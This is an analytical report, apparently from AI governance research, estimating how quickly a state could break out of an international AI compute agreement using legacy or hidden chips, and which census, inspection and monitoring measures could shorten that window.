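Koopmanschap and Barten estimate a rough upper limit on the chips available for a secret breakout. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China, which leaves about 3.4 million with other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, and put the number unaccounted for at about a million. They call the units chips, but the figures appear to be H100-equivalents, since China's 1.12 million matches the 5% share of computing power that Epoch AI gives it.

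A million chips is a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. It comes from a judgment about how many chips further work could trace, not from a count of missing ones. To assign Nvidia's chips to owners, Epoch AI estimates what a few large customers bought and puts the rest under "Other". Epoch AI can estimate Tesla's holdings with confidence but includes them in "Other" to keep its charts simple. It also names CoreWeave among the other important owners. CoreWeave's 850 megawatts of active data centres would be enough for about 600,000 H100s. Most chips under "Other" are probably doing ordinary work for companies that would readily confirm they have them.

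The unaccounted-for chips are also unlikely to belong to one party, let alone be in one place. A single cluster of a million H100-equivalents would draw about a gigawatt, nearly as much as Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, draws.

However, a party could exceed the ceiling by hiding chips whose owner is known. A government could order a company to report 50,000 working chips as scrapped and move them elsewhere. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the 1.12 million chips attributed to China are not broken down by customer. The subtraction is also sensitive to small errors, because a 5% error in the world total is as large as the whole remainder.

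Tracing a chip to its owner is easier than finding the building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI dataset that located only 15% of the world's chips. Epoch AI, which finds sites using news, permits and satellite images, estimates that by September 2026 the dataset covered 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites. Although part of the increase came from new data centres, it suggests that many sites had been missing only because nobody had looked for them yet.

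### How large a hidden site could be

Satellites detect data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Typical cooling | Visibility if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable |
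| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers on such a small building looks unusual from above. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

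Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners actively conceal them, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also describes sites above that range as hard to hide and predicts that inspectors would locate large data centres within days or weeks. It still calls undeclared chips a significant challenge for any agreement.

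The 10,000 figure comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the study does not show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may do much better, since they can also intercept communications and recruit informants. But a state hiding a cluster would do far more to avoid notice than the owners of the data centres in Clymer's sample.

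Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a steady load day and night. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A state could put tens of thousands of H100-equivalents in a mine of that size without changing the mine's power use. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because improving energy efficiency makes small clusters even harder to detect.

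Inspectors have other leads, such as infrared images and suppliers' records of specialised equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that inspectors using these methods would still struggle with sites that are underwater or very tightly secured.

A state could gather more chips by using several sites, but each site would add to the risk of discovery. Suppose it spread 250,000 H100-equivalents over 25 sites, each with an independent 5% chance of discovery in a year. The chance that inspectors would find at least one that year is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%. The sites would probably share suppliers, engineers and network links, so finding one could lead inspectors to the others.

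*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a member of the Plan A team, gives the only published estimate of how much compute a whole secret project could gather. It reports a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If the world's stock is 50 million H100-equivalents, that would be 250,000. The post's author expects a similar percentage for the United States but has studied it less.

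### What smuggling reveals

Smuggling into China shows how many AI chips can disappear from official records when people have a strong reason to move them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips have been diverted to China in two ways. First, it added up publicly alleged diversions, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure because some allegations might be false and some chips might not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell and added an allowance for sales that bypass these sellers, which gave 700,000. The largest uncertainty is the share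 of diverted chips that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts at between 10% and 80%.

Earlier estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk are broadly similar, but this adds little confidence because Epoch AI's calculation of grey-market sales borrows from the CNAS model and ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the CNAS figure. CNAS (2025) also found some more direct evidence in 132 Chinese listings for export-controlled chips. Sellers' stated stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy.

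Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged diversions. In the first, US prosecutors accuse Super Micro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. In the second, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. If the accounts are right, a few companies moved more than 200,000 H100-equivalents before the authorities stopped them.

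Aggregate trade records can reveal a large leak without showing where the chips went. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade records for individual shipments and found 50 that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than 1% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures.

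Not all the smuggled chips would be available for a secret breakout, because companies bought them for commercial work. Selling them is legal in China, so Chinese authorities may know where many of them are. But foreign inspectors would have no reliable sales records showing that these chips are in China, so the government could leave them out of its declaration when it joined an agreement. If smuggled chips still make up 3% of the world's stock, as they did at the end of 2025, China now has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents of them.

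### Buying before a deadline

Past export controls suggest that some buyers would stock up on unprotected chips before an announced cutover. While Nvidia's H20 was still mostly exempt from US controls, IFP's *The H20 Problem* warned that pending deliveries would more than double China's stock of the chip. In the three months after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch AI cites.

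Shipments to Malaysia also jumped before the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries, was due to take effect in May 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $0.4 billion a year earlier. Stockpiling could explain only part of the increase, because Malaysia was also building data centres and serving as a route for smugglers.

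Buyers facing an export control expect to lose access to the chips altogether, whereas after a cutover buyers could still get protected chips. Hoarding old chips would therefore appeal mainly to buyers who feared that a foreign government might switch the new ones off.

Chip shortages would limit how much stockpiling could increase the world total, but a determined buyer could still take a larger share. Suppose the cutover came at the end of 2027 and the world's stock grew from 50 million to 125 million H100-equivalents by then. A state that bought an extra 2% of that year's output would gain 1.5 million, more than a third of China's estimated stock today.

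Manufacturers could also stockpile chips. Nvidia had the 250,000 H200s ready while it was still waiting for Beijing to approve imports, and Epoch AI's totals exclude such unsold inventory. If a mandate went by the date of manufacture instead of the date of shipment, manufacturers could fill warehouses before the deadline and keep selling unprotected chips long after it.

### Low, middle and high quantities

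The figures below are illustrations for a cutover at the end of 2026.

| Kind of breakout | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, by the United States | 29 million | 36 million | 43 million |
| Open, by China | 2 million | 4 million | 6 million |
| Secret, by either | 10,000 | 250,000 | 1 million |

The US figures are 72% of a world stock of 40, 50 or 60 million H100-equivalents. China's are 5% of 40 million, 8% of 50 million and 10% of 60 million. All the figures count legacy chips on the country's territory, including those not yet installed.

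The low figure for a secret breakout assumes a single concealed site, of a size that satellites would usually detect if nobody hid it. The middle figure applies the Plan A team's 0.5%. The high figure assumes that one party gathers as many chips as Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for worldwide. For China, this could mean secretly collecting about two-thirds of its smuggled chips, and companies would have to give up many of them without anyone abroad noticing.

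In the middle case, China could use 16 times as many chips in an open breakout as in a secret one, and the United States could use 144 times as many. The post on Plan A also rates open failure as the more likely danger. It estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and around a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal.

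A later cutover would increase the open quantities most. If the world's stock reached 125 million by the end of 2027 and each country kept its share, the open quantities would be 2.5 times as large. The secret quantity might grow much less if fear of detection limits it, because power use and cooling can reveal a hidden site, and the GB300 offers only 25% more 8-bit computing per watt than the H100.

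## How breakout time changes year by year

A party's breakout time is the time it needs to get ready plus the time its chips need to do the work:

breakout time = preparation time + operations required / (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, meaning that a real job achieves 40% of peak speed, 1 million H100-equivalents would complete 10^27 operations, twice the largest known training run, in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same run would take 289 days with 100,000 H100-equivalents and about 8 years with 10,000. Training at 8-bit precision would halve these times because the chip runs twice as fast.

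The largest site in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents. The computing capacity of the largest site has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

The 40% may be too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for most training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. They assume lower figures for reinforcement learning. At 20%, every computing time above doubles.

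Preparation time depends mostly on where the chips are. A government that takes over a working data centre only has to remove other users and load its own software and data, which might take weeks. Chips in a warehouse need a building, power and cooling first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around 4 months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one at 12 months.

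Many treaties also require a party to give notice before withdrawing. A four-month notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a survey the same paper cites. But a party could use those months to prepare, so some of the notice period would overlap with preparation time instead of adding to it.

### The limits in published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose limits on training compute differ by up to a thousandfold. The lowest limit, 10^24 operations, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a long halt to frontier AI. That proposal would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 operations,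 while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would each ban runs above 10^27 and require licences above 10^25.

| Limit in operations | Proposal | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

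These times measure how long each cluster would take to reach the limit, excluding preparation, rather than how long it would take to build something dangerous. The largest known training run used 500 times as many operations as MIRI's limit of 10^24, so a party that slightly exceeded the limit would have a model well behind those already on the market. A low limit leaves room for algorithms to improve, but inspectors would have almost no chance of catching a violation in progress. They would have to prevent large groups of chips from falling into unmonitored hands.

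Three of the proposals therefore also restrict the size of clusters. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre those faster than 10^20. If the caps refer to 16-bit speed, they equal 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A party that kept to its cap until the day it broke out would then need 8 years to reach 10^27 operations under the first cap, or 289 days under the second. The MIRI proposal would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

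### What a single training run leaves out

Before the final training run that produces a finished model, developers run experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of total spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Total spending was therefore about 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs.

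Experiments usually run at lower utilisation than final runs, so their share of the operations is probably smaller than their share of the spending. Spending is the better guide to breakout time, because a chip running an inefficient experiment can't be used for anything else. The 289-day run on 100,000 chips becomes a project of about 8 years at OpenAI's ratio and 3.5 years at MiniMax's.

A party that copied an existing model could skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher ratio fits this, since Anthropic has accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to learn from them. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but its ratio was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars. A government that took over a leading laboratory could also skip some experiments, because the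 staff would already know which ones had failed.

Extra chips speed up research less than they speed up a training run. In Gan's model, quadrupling the compute for research only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. The size of the stock of old chips would therefore matter less to a breakout that depends on new ideas than the formula implies.

A party might also use AI systems as researchers, which would leave fewer chips for training. Better software could let the same chips run more of these researchers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to run a model of a given ability is falling, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that estimate as about 3-fold a year. At that rate, a stock of old chips that shrank by a quarter over three years could still run 20 times as many AI researchers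 of the same ability as at the start.

Twenty times as many researchers would not necessarily work 20 times as fast. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, which appears in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

### Whether the danger point stays fixed

Two views about danger give opposite answers to how old chips age. On the fixed-threshold view, danger begins at a certain capability, such as being able to design a biological weapon or automate AI research. Better algorithms let developers reach that capability with fewer operations, so the same chips become more potent every year. If requirements fell 3-fold a year and a quarter of the chips failed over three years, the 289-day run would take:

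289 / 3^3 / 0.75 = 14 days

On the moving-frontier view, a party is dangerous only if its AI is close to the best in the world. If frontier runs grew 2.5-fold a year, as total capacity does in the reference case, matching a frontier run three years later would take 15.6 times as many operations, and the same chips would need more than 16 years to perform them.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant processors for AI chips, conclude that an agreement probably only has to govern the "ever-moving frontier". They accept that any given capability will take less and less compute, but argue that the advances responsible usually also improve larger models, so parties with more compute stay ahead. Those parties can use their better AI to build defences, which makes a given capability less dangerous once others reach it.

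Aarne and Petrie still worry about old chips, and they list stockpiling chips that lack the new processors as one of the main ways to get around an agreement. They also say limits on clusters of such chips may have to tighten if models trained on them turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

The MIRI proposal starts from the fixed-threshold view. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, the size of the cluster inspectors have to find falls just as fast. Within a few years ordinary consumer computers could become dangerous, and no tolerable system of inspection could cover them all. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind current language models, which by one estimate cut compute requirements about 7-fold. A similar discovery would shorten the 289-day run to about 40 days, perhaps with little warning.

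MIRI's team also doubts that defenders can keep up. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker however good the defender's AI is. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers could have an advantage for a time before defenders finish securing their systems. If the main danger is an AI that escapes human control, a rival's more advanced AI offers little protection, particularly if nobody knows how to make that AI safe either.

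Recent experience gives the fixed-threshold view some support. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will become widely available in less than a year, partly through models that run on a personal computer. But this evidence concerns access to finished models. Developers of small models can learn from the outputs of large ones, while a party trying to be first to a forbidden capability would have no model with that capability to learn from.

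A defender of the moving-frontier view could also argue that MIRI's 3-fold rate applies when research is open, while the MIRI proposal would restrict research on AI algorithms. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so monitoring them may be feasible. If the restrictions worked, the potency of old chips would grow much more slowly.

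Which view is right depends largely on whether the agreement lets anyone advance the frontier. Aarne and Petrie's argument holds only if defenders' AI keeps improving. If the agreement freezes the frontier, that improvement stops while algorithms may continue to spread, so it is safer to plan around a fixed threshold. If the frontier advances under supervision, the result depends on how much defenders gain. With compute requirements falling 3-fold a year and 9% of chips failing annually, defences would have to multiply the effective compute needed to reach the danger point by about 2.7 each year to keep breakout time from shrinking.

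Plan A combines elements of both approaches. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, it lets compute grow but heavily limits algorithmic progress, because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects.

### How fast requirements are falling

The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covered models up to 2023 and only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Estimates that include later stages are mostly higher. Ho's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) was 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

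Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured more directly how fast the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls. For each of several score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average fell about 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

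The lines for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so the method is very sensitive to a few unusual models. One critic argued that newer models also score better because developers train them for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with extra compute when they answer. The critic still agreed that 3-fold is too low for this kind of progress.

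Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how little compute later developers need to reach a capability that someone else has already reached. They can train on data from the stronger model, and they know that the goal is achievable. These advantages would help a party trying to repeat a model from before the agreement. The rate of progress could be much lower for a party trying to build something that nobody had built, because it would lack them.

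Algorithmic progress may also be slower for anyone whose compute stays fixed. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have come from developers using more compute, which a party limited to its old chips could not do. Extrapolating these experiments to 10^23 operations gives an improvement of 2.2-fold a year, but their largest run used only 10^18 operations.

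Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how fast algorithmic efficiency improved for runs held at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubled about every 13 months, or grew 1.9-fold a year, and nearly all of the gain came from one change, the switch to the transformer. These runs are a billion times smaller than the one in the breakout examples, so the result is only weak evidence about large runs.

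The table applies each rate to the 289-day run after three years, with a quarter of the chips gone.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in requirements | Length of the run after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | None | 385 days |
| Forethought, constant small runs | 1.9-fold | 56 days |
| Experiments extrapolated to 10^23 operations | 2.2-fold | 35 days |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 14 days |
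| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold | 9 hours |
| Scher, catch-up progress | 20-fold | 1 hour |

The last two rows shouldn't be taken literally, since preparation and experiments would take far longer than the run itself, but they help explain why MIRI's team wants such a low limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 after three years. At threefold a year, the same reduction would take a little over six years.

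For an agreement that restricts research, 3-fold seems a reasonable middle assumption. It is well below the best current guesses for an unrestricted industry, but may be too high if the restrictions work well.

### Breakout times from year 0 to year 4

The illustration below assumes a cutover at the end of 2026 and a project equivalent to 10^28 operations at 40% utilisation. This covers a final training run of 10^27 operations and nine times as much chip time for everything else, which is roughly OpenAI's ratio. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire computing fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. That fleet would need almost six months to complete the project.

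The open breakout uses the middle estimate for China, 4 million H100-equivalents, and takes one month to prepare. The secret breakout uses 250,000 H100-equivalents and takes six months to prepare, because the party has to move chips and fit out hidden sites. In both cases, 9% of the chips fail each year. The operations required fall 3-fold a year under the fixed threshold and grow 2.5-fold a year under the moving frontier.

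Growth of 2.5-fold a year may be too low an estimate for the first few years. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. But laboratories cannot outgrow the rest of the industry indefinitely. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 20% of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% of it within five years.

| Breakout time in months, by starting year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
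|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, open | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Fixed threshold, secret | 44 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Moving frontier, open | 3.4 | 7.5 | 19 | 50 | 136 |
| Moving frontier, secret | 44 | 110 | Over 200 | Over 200 | Over 200 |

Under the fixed threshold, an open breakout needs less than four days of computing by the third year, so nearly all of the breakout time is preparation. The United States, with about nine times as many chips as China, would need about eight days of computing even at the cutover. China could run experiments at separate sites, so its 4 million chips would not all have to work as one system. One million linked chips could complete the final run in 29 days.

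The times for the moving frontier measure only how long it would take to match the frontier as it stood when the project began. The supervised frontier would keep advancing during a 19-month project. From about the second year, a party with only old chips could no longer catch up.

If the threshold is fixed, the 44 months for an early secret project overstate the safety margin. A party that waited a year would need only 20 months for its project, so it would finish sooner, 32 months after the cutover. When requirements fall 3-fold a year, delaying a computing job of L years by a short time d shortens it by about L × ln 3 × d. Waiting therefore leads to an earlier finish whenever L is more than 1 / ln 3 years, or about 11 months. Epoch AI gives a similar limit for commercial developers, whose training runs stop making economic sense beyond about nine months.

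The same logic applies to the 8-year run on 10,000 chips. A party could wait two years for better algorithms, then train for 11 months and finish in just under three years. During the wait, the hidden chips would be the only thing to discover, because the forbidden project would not have started.

Breakout time depends just as much on the size of the secret project. *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan's designers expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% of today's stock would be 750,000 H100-equivalents. If one party held all of it, a secret breakout at the cutover would take 19 months instead of 44. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project before allowing for detection, and with that many the breakout would take 12 months.

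### From breakout time to margin

The next table shows breakout times minus illustrative detection times, assuming that others learn of an open breakout immediately and of a secret one after 12 months.

| Margin in months, by starting year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, open | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Fixed threshold, secret | 32 | 8 | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Fixed threshold, smaller of the two | 3.4 | 1.9 | −1 | −4 | −5 |
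| Moving frontier, smaller of the two | 3.4 | 7.5 | 19 | 50 | 136 |

The agreement's margin is that of the route with the smallest margin, because a party that wants to leave others as little time as possible will choose that route. Under the fixed threshold, that route is open breakout at first and secret breakout from the second year. Better inspections would not improve the agreement's margin in the first two years but would improve it greatly afterwards. If detection took six months instead of 12, the margin for secret breakout in year 4 would be a little under one month instead of minus five months.

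Detection could also become harder over time. As compute requirements fall, a party can keep its schedule with fewer chips, which are easier to hide. A stock of 10,000 working H100s is near the lower limit of what satellites usually find. After three years of 3-fold progress a year, those chips could complete in 107 days a run that would take them 8 years today.

A positive margin is useful only if others can act within it. For this reason, Gan subtracts an implementation delay from the follower's catch-up time, and in Gan's example cooperation requires a response window of almost seven months. The two models differ too much for an exact comparison, but a month or two is very little time for governments to agree on what has happened, let alone respond.

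### When another route becomes faster

Besides using old chips, a party could break out by defeating the features on its protected chips or by manufacturing new chips without those features. How long either would take is uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the time a country would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given capability among its open research questions. The calculations below therefore take the total time for the fastest alternative as given.

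The table shows when that alternative would overtake an open breakout with legacy chips, which would end the transition period. It assumes the moving frontier, with frontier compute growing either 2.5-fold a year, as in the reference case, or fivefold a year, as it has since 2020.

| Fastest alternative takes | End of transition, 2.5-fold growth | End of transition, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
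| 6 months | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 12 months | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 24 months | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 36 months | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 10 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |

Better protection on the new chips lengthens the transition, because the slower the alternative, the longer old chips remain the fastest route. It also increases the margin at the end. The 10-year row roughly matches the MIRI proposal's estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its existing chips and the industry that makes them. MIRI admits that leaving chips in existence could make breakout time dangerously short. It accepts that risk so that people can keep using today's AI, and relies on verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

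Under the fixed threshold, the transition period never ends by itself. An open breakout with old chips takes at most 3.4 months in every year of the illustration, so an alternative that takes a year is never faster. Even if algorithmic progress stopped at the cutover and 9% of the remaining old chips failed each year, it would take about 16 years for a breakout with them to become slower than a 12-month alternative.

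The end of the transition is also less abrupt than it appears in the table, because a party can compute on its legacy chips while it works to defeat the protected ones. Suppose that defeating the protected chips takes 12 months and that China starts its breakout two years after the cutover under the moving frontier. With legacy chips alone, it needs 19 months. If it waits until it can use all its chips, it needs about 14.4 months, 12 to defeat the protected chips and 2.4 to compute. If it starts computing on the legacy chips after one month and adds the protected ones after 12, it finishes in about 13 months.

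In its suggestions for further work, *Plan A* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson criticised the plan for adding "dry tinder", extra compute that a party could quickly redirect to forbidden research if the agreement broke down. Under the fixed threshold, a party that defeated the protections on its chips after a few years would need almost no computing time, so its breakout time by that route would be almost entirely the time it took to defeat the protections.

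## Measures that bring old chips under control sooner

Governments could count legacy chips, inspect them, restrict them with added devices or firmware, or destroy them, instead of waiting for them to fall behind. The table gives rough estimates for a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents.

| Measure | Time needed | Legacy capacity it could reach | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census and register | 100 days for most chips, 2 years for the smallest clusters | 95% to 98.5% | Owners can use the chips as before |
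| Inspection at declared sites | 4 months to 2 years | Nearly everything on the register | The host country can expel the inspectors |
| Sensors and network taps | Months to years | Chips at known sites | Small undeclared workloads and open withdrawal |
| Licences through firmware | About 1 year | Under 10% for Hopper alone, about 60% with Blackwell | Owners can refuse the update or attack the chip |
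| Secure processors and enclosures | 1 to 3 years | Chips at known sites, in servers that can take them | Attacks on the added hardware |
| Destruction | Depends on funding | Whatever owners hand over | Hidden chips |

### A census and a register

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes starting with a census of existing chips, using chipmakers' sales records and any existing government registers. Inspectors would then make random visits to check that registered owners still had their chips and had not built them into a powerful undeclared cluster. They would also search data centres for unregistered clusters. After the census, manufacturers would recall and retrofit some of the chips, but the paper does not estimate how many.

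They expect the census to cover most chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own them and already keep records for export controls. Other estimates are consistent with this. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that a million H100-equivalents were unaccounted for, about 5% of the stock they studied, and Plan A's designers expect to miss 1.5%.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the register instead of every chip. If they check a fraction p, their chance of noticing at least one of n missing chips is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Checking one chip in a thousand would expose the loss of 1,000 chips 63% of the time, and the loss of 5,000 more than 99% of the time. The visits have to be unpredictable, though. The Chip Security Act would accept "periodic" audits of exported chips, and Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrived.

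Random checks also miss chips that never entered the register. Aarne and Petrie accept that a government could make companies falsify their records, for instance by reporting working chips as scrapped. The MIRI proposal partly addresses this by counting every broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

### Whether the missing chips would be marginal

Aarne and Petrie argue that a census could probably make untracked compute "comparable to other marginal sources of compute", such as consumer chips. This is easy to accept for the total quantity of compute. A census that missed 1.5% to 5% of the present stock would leave 0.75 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents untracked, while 20 million gaming cards like the RTX 4090 would amount to nearly 7 million H100-equivalents.

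However, a breakout depends on how much computing one party can gather and link. Aarne and Petrie think a party that tried to collect a large share of the world's gaming cards would be detected. Collecting 1% of those 20 million cards would yield about 70,000 H100-equivalents, with little memory and slow connections. A state might hide 250,000 H100-equivalents of data-centre chips with their servers and fast networks, which would be far more useful.

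The claim is stronger if, as Aarne and Petrie believe, an agreement only has to govern a moving frontier. In the reference case, 250,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 0.5% of world capacity at the cutover to 0.03% three years later. With a fixed threshold, both these chips and the gaming cards become more capable each year, so the comparison is not very reassuring.

### Putting existing chips under inspection

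MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most developed plan for existing chips, and that plan would start without waiting for new hardware. MIRI's team argues that even if new production were monitored perfectly, enough old chips would remain to train a dangerous system, whatever their share of the total.

The plan covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, their servers exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or they work together on a job. Each country would have 120 days to bring its clusters into declared sites and submit a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

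An appendix to the plan sets out a more gradual schedule:

| Deadline | Size of clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 |
| Year 2 | Above 16 |

The two-year deadline for the smallest clusters conflicts with the 120 days in the draft treaty, but MIRI's team describes its numbers as guesses that need more study. The first deadline is plausible only if governments have already located the large sites, as the plan assumes. Most of the capacity would come under monitoring early, since Epoch AI estimates that 86 sites already account for 44% of the world's AI compute.

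Owners would keep their chips, and most large data centres would stay where they are. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger sites, and their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting before any agreement, with tax incentives for universities and small companies that put their chips in large data centres.

Inspectors could allow the chips to run existing models while making large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which groups of 128 chips keep their fast links to one another but get only slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text to users, but not the constant updates that chips exchange during training. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see anyone's code. Under the MIRI plan, owners would have to switch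 off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

These measures are much more intrusive than waiting for dilution. Foreign inspectors would need continuous access to commercial data centres and some military ones, and companies would lose computing power wherever chips ran slowly or not at all. The number of large sites is manageable by the standards of nuclear inspection, since the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Small clusters would probably take more work for less benefit. The MIRI proposal would allow lighter inspection of sensitive sites, but warns that unequal treatment could look unfair.

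The intrusion is worthwhile mainly in the first two years if the frontier keeps moving, but if the threshold is fixed, it stays worthwhile for as long as the chips work.

Inspection does not stop a government that withdraws openly. MIRI's team answers that concentrated chips are easier to watch and to strike in a crisis, and that the prospect of a strike would deter withdrawal. An agreement that relies on this deterrent needs members willing to attack a rival's data centres.

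### Monitoring from outside the chip

Inspectors could add instruments that don't depend on the chips' own security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between servers, and sensors that measure power use and other physical signals. Analysts would compare the readings with the workloads the owner declared, and rerun randomly chosen parts of those workloads on computers that both sides trust.

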